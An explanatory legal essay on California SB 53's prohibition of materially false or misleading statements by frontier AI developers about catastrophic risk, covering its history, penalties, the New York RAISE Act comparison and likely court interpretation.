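# California SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk

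## What SB 53 is and what its ban on false statements says

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train such models must publish documents about the most severe dangers the models could pose, report serious incidents to the state, and leave employees free to raise concerns. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about those dangers.

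The National Law Review, in *California's SB 53* (2026), described California as the first state to impose broad safety and transparency requirements on developers of advanced models. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, contrasted SB 53's focus on developers with laws aimed at "deployers", the businesses that use another company's model to deal with customers.

### Whom the law covers

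The version of the bill that became law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is trained on broad data and can do a wide range of tasks. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which the model gets rewards for good answers, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model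 is a frontier model.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The law therefore covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, possibly months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small frontier developer owned by a corporation with revenue above that amount counts as large even if it sells nothing itself. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few sales does not count as large, because the threshold is based on revenue, not funding or valuation. Since the previous year's revenue is used, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million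 in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027.

Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. The law's definitions may change, because by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether they still fit the technology and advise the Legislature on updates.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in SB 53 than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of the following:

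- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

A danger has to meet every part of this definition. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not qualify even if it did more harm than a terrorist attack, because there is no single incident and no listed cause. The definition also excludes hiring discrimination and job losses. It covers only some cyberattacks. If a criminal steers the model through each step of a break-in, a human is supervising the conduct, so on a plain reading the entry on cyberattacks does not apply.

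The definition of catastrophic risk also expressly excludes information that a model gives out if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Loss of equity value is not property damage, so an incident that cut a company's market value by $10 billion would add nothing towards the $1 billion threshold.

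A statement can concern catastrophic risk even if nobody has been harmed. One example is a claim on release day that a new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

### The documents the law calls for

The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 requires four kinds of document.

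- The framework is a large frontier developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds it uses, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- The transparency report comes out before or together with a new or substantially modified frontier model; every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a large one has to add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
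- Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the developer's own use of its models, go from large frontier developers to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- Incident reports go from any frontier developer to OES within 15 days of the discovery of a critical safety incident, for example a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury; where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

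A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it includes the required content. Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

The public can read the framework and the transparency report, except for redactions that the developer considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The summaries and incident reports sent to OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

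None of these documents has to show that a model meets a particular level of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill from two and a half weeks before the signing, and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Two companies may both satisfy the law's publication rules even if one describes a demanding programme of tests and the other a minimal one. Readers can compare the companies only by these descriptions, so it matters a good deal whether the descriptions are true.

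### The ban

The ban is in subdivision (e) of section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. It consists of two prohibitions and an exemption, each one sentence long.

The first prohibition, the risk clause, applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about its management of that risk. Suppose a company's tests show that a new model can guide a novice through the release of a pathogen that could kill hundreds. Announcing that the tests found no such ability would be a clear violation. A false claim that a filter blocks all such requests would also fall under the clause, as a statement about managing the risk.

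The compliance clause applies only to large frontier developers. It covers what a developer tells others about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". For example, a company's framework might promise outside testing before each release, and the company might then announce such testing for a model no outsider has seen. That statement is false, and because it is about procedure, the company cannot defend it by showing that the model turned out to be harmless.

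SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework. A company can breach this duty without breaching the compliance clause, and vice versa. If it skips a test that its framework requires and admits it, it has broken the duty to comply but has made no false statement. If it skips the test and claims to have run it, it may have broken both rules.

Neither clause specifies a medium or limits the ban to documents that SB 53 requires. On its face, the wording covers blog posts and interviews as well as system cards.

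Both clauses exempt any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company's testers use the best methods available, find no dangerous ability in a model and report that result. If an outside researcher proves them wrong six months later by drawing out the ability with a new technique, the company would still have a strong claim to the exemption. The result could differ if the testers had spent only an afternoon on the question, because the statement must be reasonable as well as made in good faith. SB 53 does not define "materially", "misleading" or "reasonable", so a court would have to take their meaning from elsewhere in the law.

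### Who can enforce it

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer that makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, report an incident, or comply with its framework. Only the Attorney General may bring a civil action to recover the penalty.

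Customers, competitors and campaign groups cannot sue under SB 53 over a false safety claim, because the law gives them no private right of action for noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for a disclosure that the law protects, but only over the retaliation and not over the false statement.

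A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The total could rise if a court found several violations in one announcement, or counted each repetition as a new violation. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

The risk clause binds every frontier developer, but the penalty section covers only large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about catastrophic risk would be breaking the law but would face no penalty under section 22757.15. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the act makes the same distinction, listing the false-statement rule among the duties of all frontier developers and the penalties as applying to large ones.

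The ban may not make safety claims enforceable. If a company misdescribes its tests, only one party can sue it under this law, it can probably afford the penalty, and the law exempts reasonable mistakes. Still, SB 53 is the first California statute to deal specifically with what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk.

The ban may also change how developers word their claims. A company that fears a penalty may check its statements more carefully before publishing them, but it may also make fewer of them or hedge them until nobody could prove them false. SB 53 puts some limit on silence by requiring large frontier developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results each time they release a new frontier model, but this requirement does much less to prevent vague statements.

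## 2023 to September 2025: from voluntary safety promises to a narrowed ban

### What a safety promise was worth

The largest AI developers were already voluntarily doing much of what SB 53 requires. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models before release and report publicly on what the models could do. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes such frameworks as advance commitments to take certain safety measures if a model crosses a certain threshold of dangerous capability. A company might promise to tighten security around a model's weights once the model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

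At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

A company that broke these promises faced bad publicity but no dedicated penalty. Companies could also rewrite their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The experts who advised California's governor noted that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may not violate any existing law, a point the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its July 2025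 analysis of SB 53. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of law, so an employee who reported such a release might have had no protection.

A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it was to hold a developer to its word. Google released the model in March, describing the release as experimental, but did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until April. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The Seoul text called for public transparency but set no deadline for a report on each model, so both sides could claim to be right. The delay mattered to the public because Google disclosed in the card that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

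xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that later supported SB 53, noticed in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the framework in August.

A ban on false statements would have done little about either delay, because a delay is not a false statement. SB 53 addresses delays through its publication duties. The ban applies more to what companies say when critics challenge them. If a large frontier developer now responds to a challenge by claiming that it has followed its framework, the compliance clause covers that claim. In 2025, critics could only dispute such a claim in public, unless they could bring the dispute under an older law on deceptive business practices.

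### SB 1047 and "trust but verify"

Wiener first tried to make safety promises binding in 2024 with SB 1047, which was much more ambitious than SB 53. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before training it, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

SB 1047 would also have checked whether developers told the truth. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a developer would have had to re-evaluate its safety procedures every year and submit a statement that it was in compliance. Independent auditors would have examined whether it was. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol. The Attorney General could therefore have compared the compliance statement a developer submitted to that office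 with the full protocol.

Earlier drafts required developers to make the yearly certification under penalty of perjury, and some opponents warned that developers could go to prison over honest errors. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed the meaning of perjury among the four most significant points that opponents had misrepresented. Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Wiener nonetheless removed the provision in August 2024. The question of what a developer must have known when making a false statement came up again with SB 53.

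Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

He then commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It appeared on 17 June 2025. Supporters of SB 53 summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

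The working group would trust developers to disclose what they know about their models, since nobody else knows as much. It cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a warning of what happens when companies keep internal research to themselves. To let others verify what developers disclose, the group recommended evaluation by independent third parties, better protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. It argued that disclosure alone was not enough because a developer can only disclose what it has found out, which may not be much when the technology is new and complex. Outside evaluators would be more numerous and varied than a company's own testers, and would have no commercial ties to it.

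A ban on false statements gives the public more reason to trust disclosures, but it does not verify them. The Assembly committee did not trace the ban to a recommendation by the working group in either of its two analyses of SB 53.

### The ban in July 2025

SB 53 began in 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, before it contained any ban on false statements. Wiener added the publication duties and the ban in amendments dated 8 July.

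The 8 July version of the bill prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, with no exemption for honest mistakes. The prohibition applied to any developer, whatever its revenue, that had trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. That version left the amount of the penalty blank.

The committee heard the bill on 16 July. With Wiener's agreement, it extended the ban to statements about a developer's "implementation of or compliance with its safety and security protocol", the document that SB 53 now calls a framework. The committee did not explain this change separately, but said its amendments as a whole were meant to increase accountability and public trust. The change removed a possible defence. Under the earlier wording, a company that falsely claimed to have followed every step of its protocol might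 have argued that the claim was about paperwork, not about how it managed catastrophic risk.

The committee also added yearly audits by independent third parties, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing market time to grow. Auditors would have had to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and identify any part that was too unclear for them to tell. Having to identify unclear parts would have given developers a reason to write precisely. The ban alone does not, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is so vague that a claim to have kept it is almost impossible to disprove.

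Finally, the committee replaced the blank penalty with a scale. The maximum depended on whether the developer knew of the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. A developer whose first violation was unknowing and harmless could have avoided a penalty by fixing it within 30 days.

### The amendments of September 2025

The amendments of 5 September narrowed the bill considerably. They included the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its second analysis, six days later, and gave a single reason for all of them, to address the opposition's concerns.

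The $10 million maximum had applied only to the worst kind of repeated violation, so the cut in the penalty was not a simple drop from one figure to the other.

| Kind of violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in September |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, without such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
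| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine stayed the same for a developer's first lie about a serious danger but fell by 90% for a repeat offense. For careless false statements, the maximum rose, by a hundredfold in the mildest cases. The amount must still depend on the severity of the violation, however, and a court would be unlikely to award anything near $1 million for a harmless mistake. The 30-day period for correcting violations was also removed. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

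The good-faith exemption was probably a response to industry objections. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had written that the ban needed an intent standard "such as 'intentionally', or at least 'intentionally or recklessly'". An "intentionally" standard would have required the state to show that a developer set out to mislead. Recklessness is easier to prove, because the state need only show that the developer knew of a serious risk that the statement was false and made it anyway. The exemption as passed adopted neither standard, so a developer that honestly believes a false statement can still be liable if the belief was unreasonable. But it does protect a careful developer whose tests turn out to be wrong, which the July text did not. The objections that the committee reprinted in September do not include the request for an intent standard.

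Other changes made a false statement harder to discover, though it still carried a penalty. The bill no longer required audits, although the committee noted that they had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who sees that a company has misreported test results has less protection than an employee responsible for managing the same risks. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and instead had only to send confidential summaries to OES.

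Some of the September amendments made the bill stricter for developers. The July text required them to write, implement and publish a protocol, and the September text added a requirement to comply with it. The amendments also split the ban into its two present clauses. In July the committee had limited the whole ban to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The split extended the risk clause to smaller frontier developers, though without a penalty for them.

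According to the Senate floor analysis of September 2025, California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to implement the bill, and said it could not do so without additional funding. The estimate included receiving incident reports, a task that the September amendments moved to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), so pursuing false statements alone should cost less.

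### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. They argued that the bill required little beyond what large developers had already promised. Supporters included AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the University of California.

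Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It wrote in its letter that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other frontier companies already followed, and that companies would have to answer for the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties. It warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic had its own interest in the bill, since a company that already pays for testing and disclosure gains if its competitors have to do so too. But the argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, because a promise that costs money is hard to keep if rivals can drop theirs without penalty.

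The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill outright. Chamber of Progress argued in July that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies might face liability over assumptions about what a model could enable rather than anything it had done. This worry is fair for a ban on false statements, because a claim about a catastrophe that has not happened is hard to prove true or false. The September amendments tightened the definition but could not remove that difficulty.

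The coalition around the California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless the Legislature amended it. One of its objections in July was that a developer should not have to stick to a safeguard just because it is in the published framework if a better one becomes available. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks as long as they do so openly. A company that quietly switches to a better safeguard but still claims to follow the old framework could still face penalties, even if the switch made its model safer.

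The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it seventeen days later.

### New York and the knowledge test

New York's Legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill also contained a clause on false statements, but according to the National Law Review's summary, it applied only to developers that "knowingly" made "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents the act required.

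Suppose a company announces that its testers had found no sign that a new model can help with biological weapons. They had found such signs, but the employee who wrote the announcement never asked them. Under a knowledge test, the state has to show that the company knew the statement was false. The company would reply that the employee did not know, and a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. Under California's rule, the company has a much weaker defence, because it is hardly reasonable to announce test results without asking the people who ran the tests.

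A knowledge standard also gives developers a reason not to examine their models closely. A company that hardly tests its model knows little about it, so it can make confident statements without knowingly lying. In California, such a company might lose the exemption even if it were sincere.

In the less common reverse case, an executive might announce that a safeguard works, relying on test reports that would convince any careful reader, while privately knowing that someone rigged the tests. Under a law that tested only whether the reports justified the statement, the executive might escape liability, whereas a knowledge test would catch the lie. California requires both good faith and reasonableness, so as far as the speaker's state of mind is concerned, its rule covers the deliberate lies that a knowledge test catches and careless falsehoods too.

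New York's original clause was broader in some other respects. It mentioned omissions, which California's ban does not. On a plain reading, it also covered any knowing falsehood in the documents, however minor, because "materially" qualified only "misleading". But it did not cover statements in blog posts or interviews.

A knowledge test does, however, spare honest developers from having to predict what a court will consider reasonable. That is hard to predict because nobody has settled how much testing is enough to support a claim that a model is safe. Without that uncertainty, developers may speak more freely about their findings, including those they are unsure of. But the test also leaves careless claims unpunished, and these are probably more common than outright lies.

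New York dropped its test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, and the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended clause has two parts, as California's does, one for all frontier developers and one for large ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes the clause without the word "knowingly".

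The maximum penalties also fell. The bill the Legislature passed set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that compared the two states' bills. When Hochul signed the bill, her office announced new maximums of $1 million and $3 million. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Until then, only California's version of the ban is in force.

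## The enacted text: what the Attorney General would have to prove

No court has yet interpreted SB 53's ban on false statements. A judge would probably look to securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors, and to consumer protection law, because both have decades of decisions on what "material" and "misleading" mean. Those decisions are only analogies, because both bodies of law protect people who are deciding how to use their money, and most of the people whom a false safety claim could mislead are not buying or investing.

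To recover a penalty, the Attorney General would have to prove that a large frontier developer made a statement about a subject the ban covers, that the statement was false or misleading, and that the falsehood was material. As in most California civil cases, the Attorney General would have to show that each of these is more likely true than not.

The Attorney General would not have to prove intent. The July 2025 draft in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) set different penalties for knowing and unknowing violations, but the enacted law does not. A developer's state of mind matters only for the good-faith exemption and perhaps for the size of the penalty. Unlike a private plaintiff in a fraud case, the Attorney General would also not have to find anyone who believed the statement or lost money because of it.

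### Who spoke, and where

The ban applies to a developer that "makes" a statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. By that test, a developer makes the statements in its system cards, its official blog posts and its chief executive's speeches. It does not make a statement that a trade association issues, even if the developer supplied the facts. An outside evaluator makes the statements in its own report, but a developer that repeats the report's conclusions in a system card probably makes those statements too.

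It is harder to say whether an engineer's post on a personal account counts as the company's statement. Employers are generally responsible for what employees say as part of their jobs, so a court would ask whether speaking about the model was part of the engineer's job.

Other parts of SB 53 support reading "statement" as broadly as the wording of the ban allows. The penalty section treats failing to publish a compliant "document" and making a forbidden "statement" as separate violations, so the two words probably have different meanings. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally.

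A developer could answer that the ban sits in a section almost entirely about documents, and that courts often read penalty laws narrowly. This argument is weaker because a court would have to add a restriction that the Legislature left out.

The statement does not have to be public either. On its face, the ban covers a sales pitch to a hospital, a presentation to investors and a confidential summary for OES.

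Section 47 of California's Civil Code protects speakers from most civil liability for statements, including testimony, in legislative and other official proceedings. In 2008 a California appeals court relied partly on this privilege in rejecting a district attorney's suit against Pacific Lumber, a timber company, over false data it had allegedly given state officials. Courts make exceptions where the privilege would defeat a more specific law. An exception seems likely for summaries sent to OES, since SB 53 requires them and they would be of little use if developers could falsify them. An exception for testimony to a legislative committee seems less likely, because the ban can work without covering it. A witness who lies under oath can still be prosecuted for perjury.

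### Which clause covers the statement

A statement can fall under the risk clause without containing the words "catastrophic risk". "Our model cannot plan a cyberattack on a power grid by itself" would probably qualify. So would "nobody outside the company can copy our model weights", because it is a claim about managing the risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk gives developers an argument because it covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass harm. A company that had falsely denied a dangerous ability might say that the ability was too weak to create a material risk, so its statement was not about catastrophic risk. If a court accepted this, the Attorney General would have to prove that the danger was real before addressing whether the company lied about it. But the ban covers statements *about* catastrophic risk, and denying that a risk exists is a statement about that risk.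 The argument works better for statements that only mention related subjects. For example, a claim that a model scored 80% on a general biology exam is about biology, unless the company offers the score as evidence of safety.

The compliance clause covers a false claim to have followed the framework, even if the claim concerns a minor step, as long as the falsehood was material. The statement "We ran every test in our framework and found no dangerous abilities" can fall under both clauses.

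For a large developer, it makes little difference which clause applies, since the maximum penalty is the same. The compliance clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers. If one publishes a framework voluntarily and falsely claims to follow it, it breaks the ban only if the claim is also about catastrophic risk or its management. Falsely claiming to have tested whether a model could help with biological weapons would probably break the ban, but falsely claiming to have done the framework's yearly review on time might not.

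### False or misleading

A statement is false if it does not match the facts at the time. A company that exaggerated its model's dangers, whether to impress investors or to win support for rules that would burden competitors, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, as would a company that hid them.

"Misleading" extends the ban to statements that are literally true. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, said that it considers the overall impression a claim creates, and that accurate information in the text may not correct a false headline. By analogy, a launch post headed "No biological weapons risk" could be misleading even if the system card reports the contradictory test results on page 140.

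The ban does not mention omissions. The same July draft would have forbidden auditors of AI companies to "omit a material fact" from their reports, so the drafters knew how to write such a rule but did not write one for developers. A developer could argue from this contrast that it never has to volunteer bad news.

That argument would protect complete silence but probably not a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal rule against securities fraud does not cover pure omissions, where a company says nothing on a subject. The rule does cover half-truths, where the company speaks but leaves out a fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. For example, a system card might list four tests in which a model showed no dangerous ability and leave out a fifth in which it did. Each sentence would be true, but readers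 would assume the list was complete or at least representative.

SB 53 expressly allows some omissions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction permit. Readers who know that something is missing are less likely to be misled. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract that required secrecy about a classified test would justify saying nothing about the test, but would hardly justify denying that it took place.

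A large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, which leaves room for a different kind of half-truth. Suppose it drops a requirement for outside testing on 1 March, releases a model without it on 10 March, announces that the release "complied with our framework", and publishes the revised framework on 30 March. If the change took effect on 1 March, the announcement is literally true. But anyone who checks it at the time will find the old framework online and conclude that outside testing took place, so the announcement is probably misleading.

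Claims about what an AI model might do are often opinions, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

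The Court also set a limit that would help AI developers. Readers do not expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company need not mention the doubts. Similarly, a developer need not disclose every tester's worry alongside its overall judgement. The limit would not cover a worry that the whole testing team shared.

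Unlike SB 53's ban, the law interpreted in *Omnicare* expressly covers omissions. A California court could still follow *Omnicare*, because its reasoning concerns when an opinion is misleading, and SB 53 bans misleading statements.

### Material

The Attorney General would have to prove that a false statement was "materially" false. If a system card reports 200 test questions and the real number was 198, the statement is false but not materially so, because nobody would act differently on learning the truth. The wording leaves a slight doubt about whether "materially" also applies to "misleading", but the most natural reading is that it does.

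In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it need not change the vote.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the shareholder or the vote. The Legislature's findings mention policymakers, the government and the public, and describe a need for timely and accurate information about risks. The reasonable reader could therefore be a legislator considering new rules, a business choosing a model, or a resident who wants to know whether the technology is dangerous. The choice of reader can change whether a statement is misleading. A statistician may conclude from "We found no statistically significant effect" only that the test was small, while many other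 readers will take it to mean that there was no effect. One solution, from the FTC's 1983 statement, is to judge a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A technical appendix would then be judged by how an expert would understand it, and a launch post by how an ordinary reader would.

The securities case *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) provides a test for materiality that suits catastrophic risk well. A company had denied being in merger talks, and the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. On that test, a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill a thousand people is probably material.

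*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned reports that a cold remedy had caused some users to lose their sense of smell. The manufacturer argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant, so investors did not need to know about them. The Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test, because doctors, regulators and investors all act on weaker evidence. Tests of dangerous AI abilities are often small, so developers will probably make the same argument.

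The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material. If a court borrowed this presumption, it would have little left to decide about the materiality of most statements under the risk clause, apart from trivial errors.

Vague praise is the main kind of safety claim that the ban would not cover. The FTC generally does not pursue "puffing", exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite company's promise of "crystal clear" pictures as a boast, but its promise of 50 channels as a factual claim that it had to fulfill. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" resembles the boast, while "Our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons" resembles the factual claim. "Our safeguards are industry-leading" falls between them, because a reader could in principle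 check it by comparing companies.

### Good faith and reasonableness

The exemption covers a statement only if the developer honestly believed it and the statement itself, not just the testing behind it, was reasonable. Suppose a developer has run a careful two-week study and found no sign that its model can help with chemical weapons. It could reasonably say, "We found no sign of this ability in a two-week study." If it instead said, "The model does not have this ability," it would be claiming much more than two weeks of testing can show, and a court could find that statement unreasonable on the same evidence. The developer's own framework would be an obvious standard of comparison. For example, a company that has promised three kinds of test before release will find it hard to defend a confident claim based on one.

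A reasonable denial from March can keep its protection even if a dangerous ability is discovered in June. But repeating the denial in July would be a new statement, and the company would have to defend it based on what it knew then. It is an open question whether a company keeps making a statement by leaving it on its website, so a prudent company would correct the page.

Cases are harder when staff know of a result that the spokesperson does not. A spokesperson who never asked the testers has a weak defence. But if the spokesperson did ask, and a manager anxious to meet the release date left the bad result out of the summary, then the spokesperson was honest and arguably careful, even though the company as a whole had the information.

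Section 2332 of California's Civil Code, which deals with a similar problem, treats an employer as having notice of whatever an employee knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. The manager ought to have passed on the result, so a court could hold that the company knew of it and that its statement was unreasonable. It is less clear whether a court would find that the company lacked good faith. In securities fraud cases, federal courts often look at the state of mind of the person who made or approved the statement, and are reluctant to infer a guilty state of mind by combining what several employees knew. A court might therefore find that the company acted in good faith but unreasonably. The Attorney General would still defeat the exemption, because it requires both good faith and reasonableness.

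If a junior tester had deliberately destroyed the result, the company would have a much stronger defense. Even a careful process can miss sabotage, and the law requires only that the statement was reasonable.

### Who has to prove the exemption

SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. Section 500 of California's Evidence Code gives each party the burden of proving the facts essential to its claim or defence, unless another law provides otherwise. California courts also follow a long-standing rule, which the state Supreme Court applied in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), that whoever claims an exemption from a general law must prove that the exemption applies. Under these rules, the developer would probably have to prove good faith and reasonableness.

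The wording supports putting the burden of proving the exemption on the developer. The ban comes first, in complete sentences, and a separate paragraph then provides that it "does not apply" to certain statements, which is the usual form of an exemption. This is also fair, because the developer has the test logs and knows who read them.

A developer could point to the September 2025 summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described the provision as clarifying that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" one made reasonably and in good faith. On that reading, the Attorney General would have to prove that the statement was unreasonable or not made in good faith. But the summary is a committee's paraphrase, and the enacted wording is different.

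A developer's second reply could be that the Legislature expressly places the burden of proof on companies when it wants to, and did not do so for false statements. In a whistleblower's lawsuit under SB 53, once the employee has shown that protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the act gives the developer "the burden of proof" to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This contrast is weaker support than it seems, because the whistleblower provision needs express words to set an unusually high standard of proof. For an ordinary exemption, the Legislature could rely on the ordinary rule.

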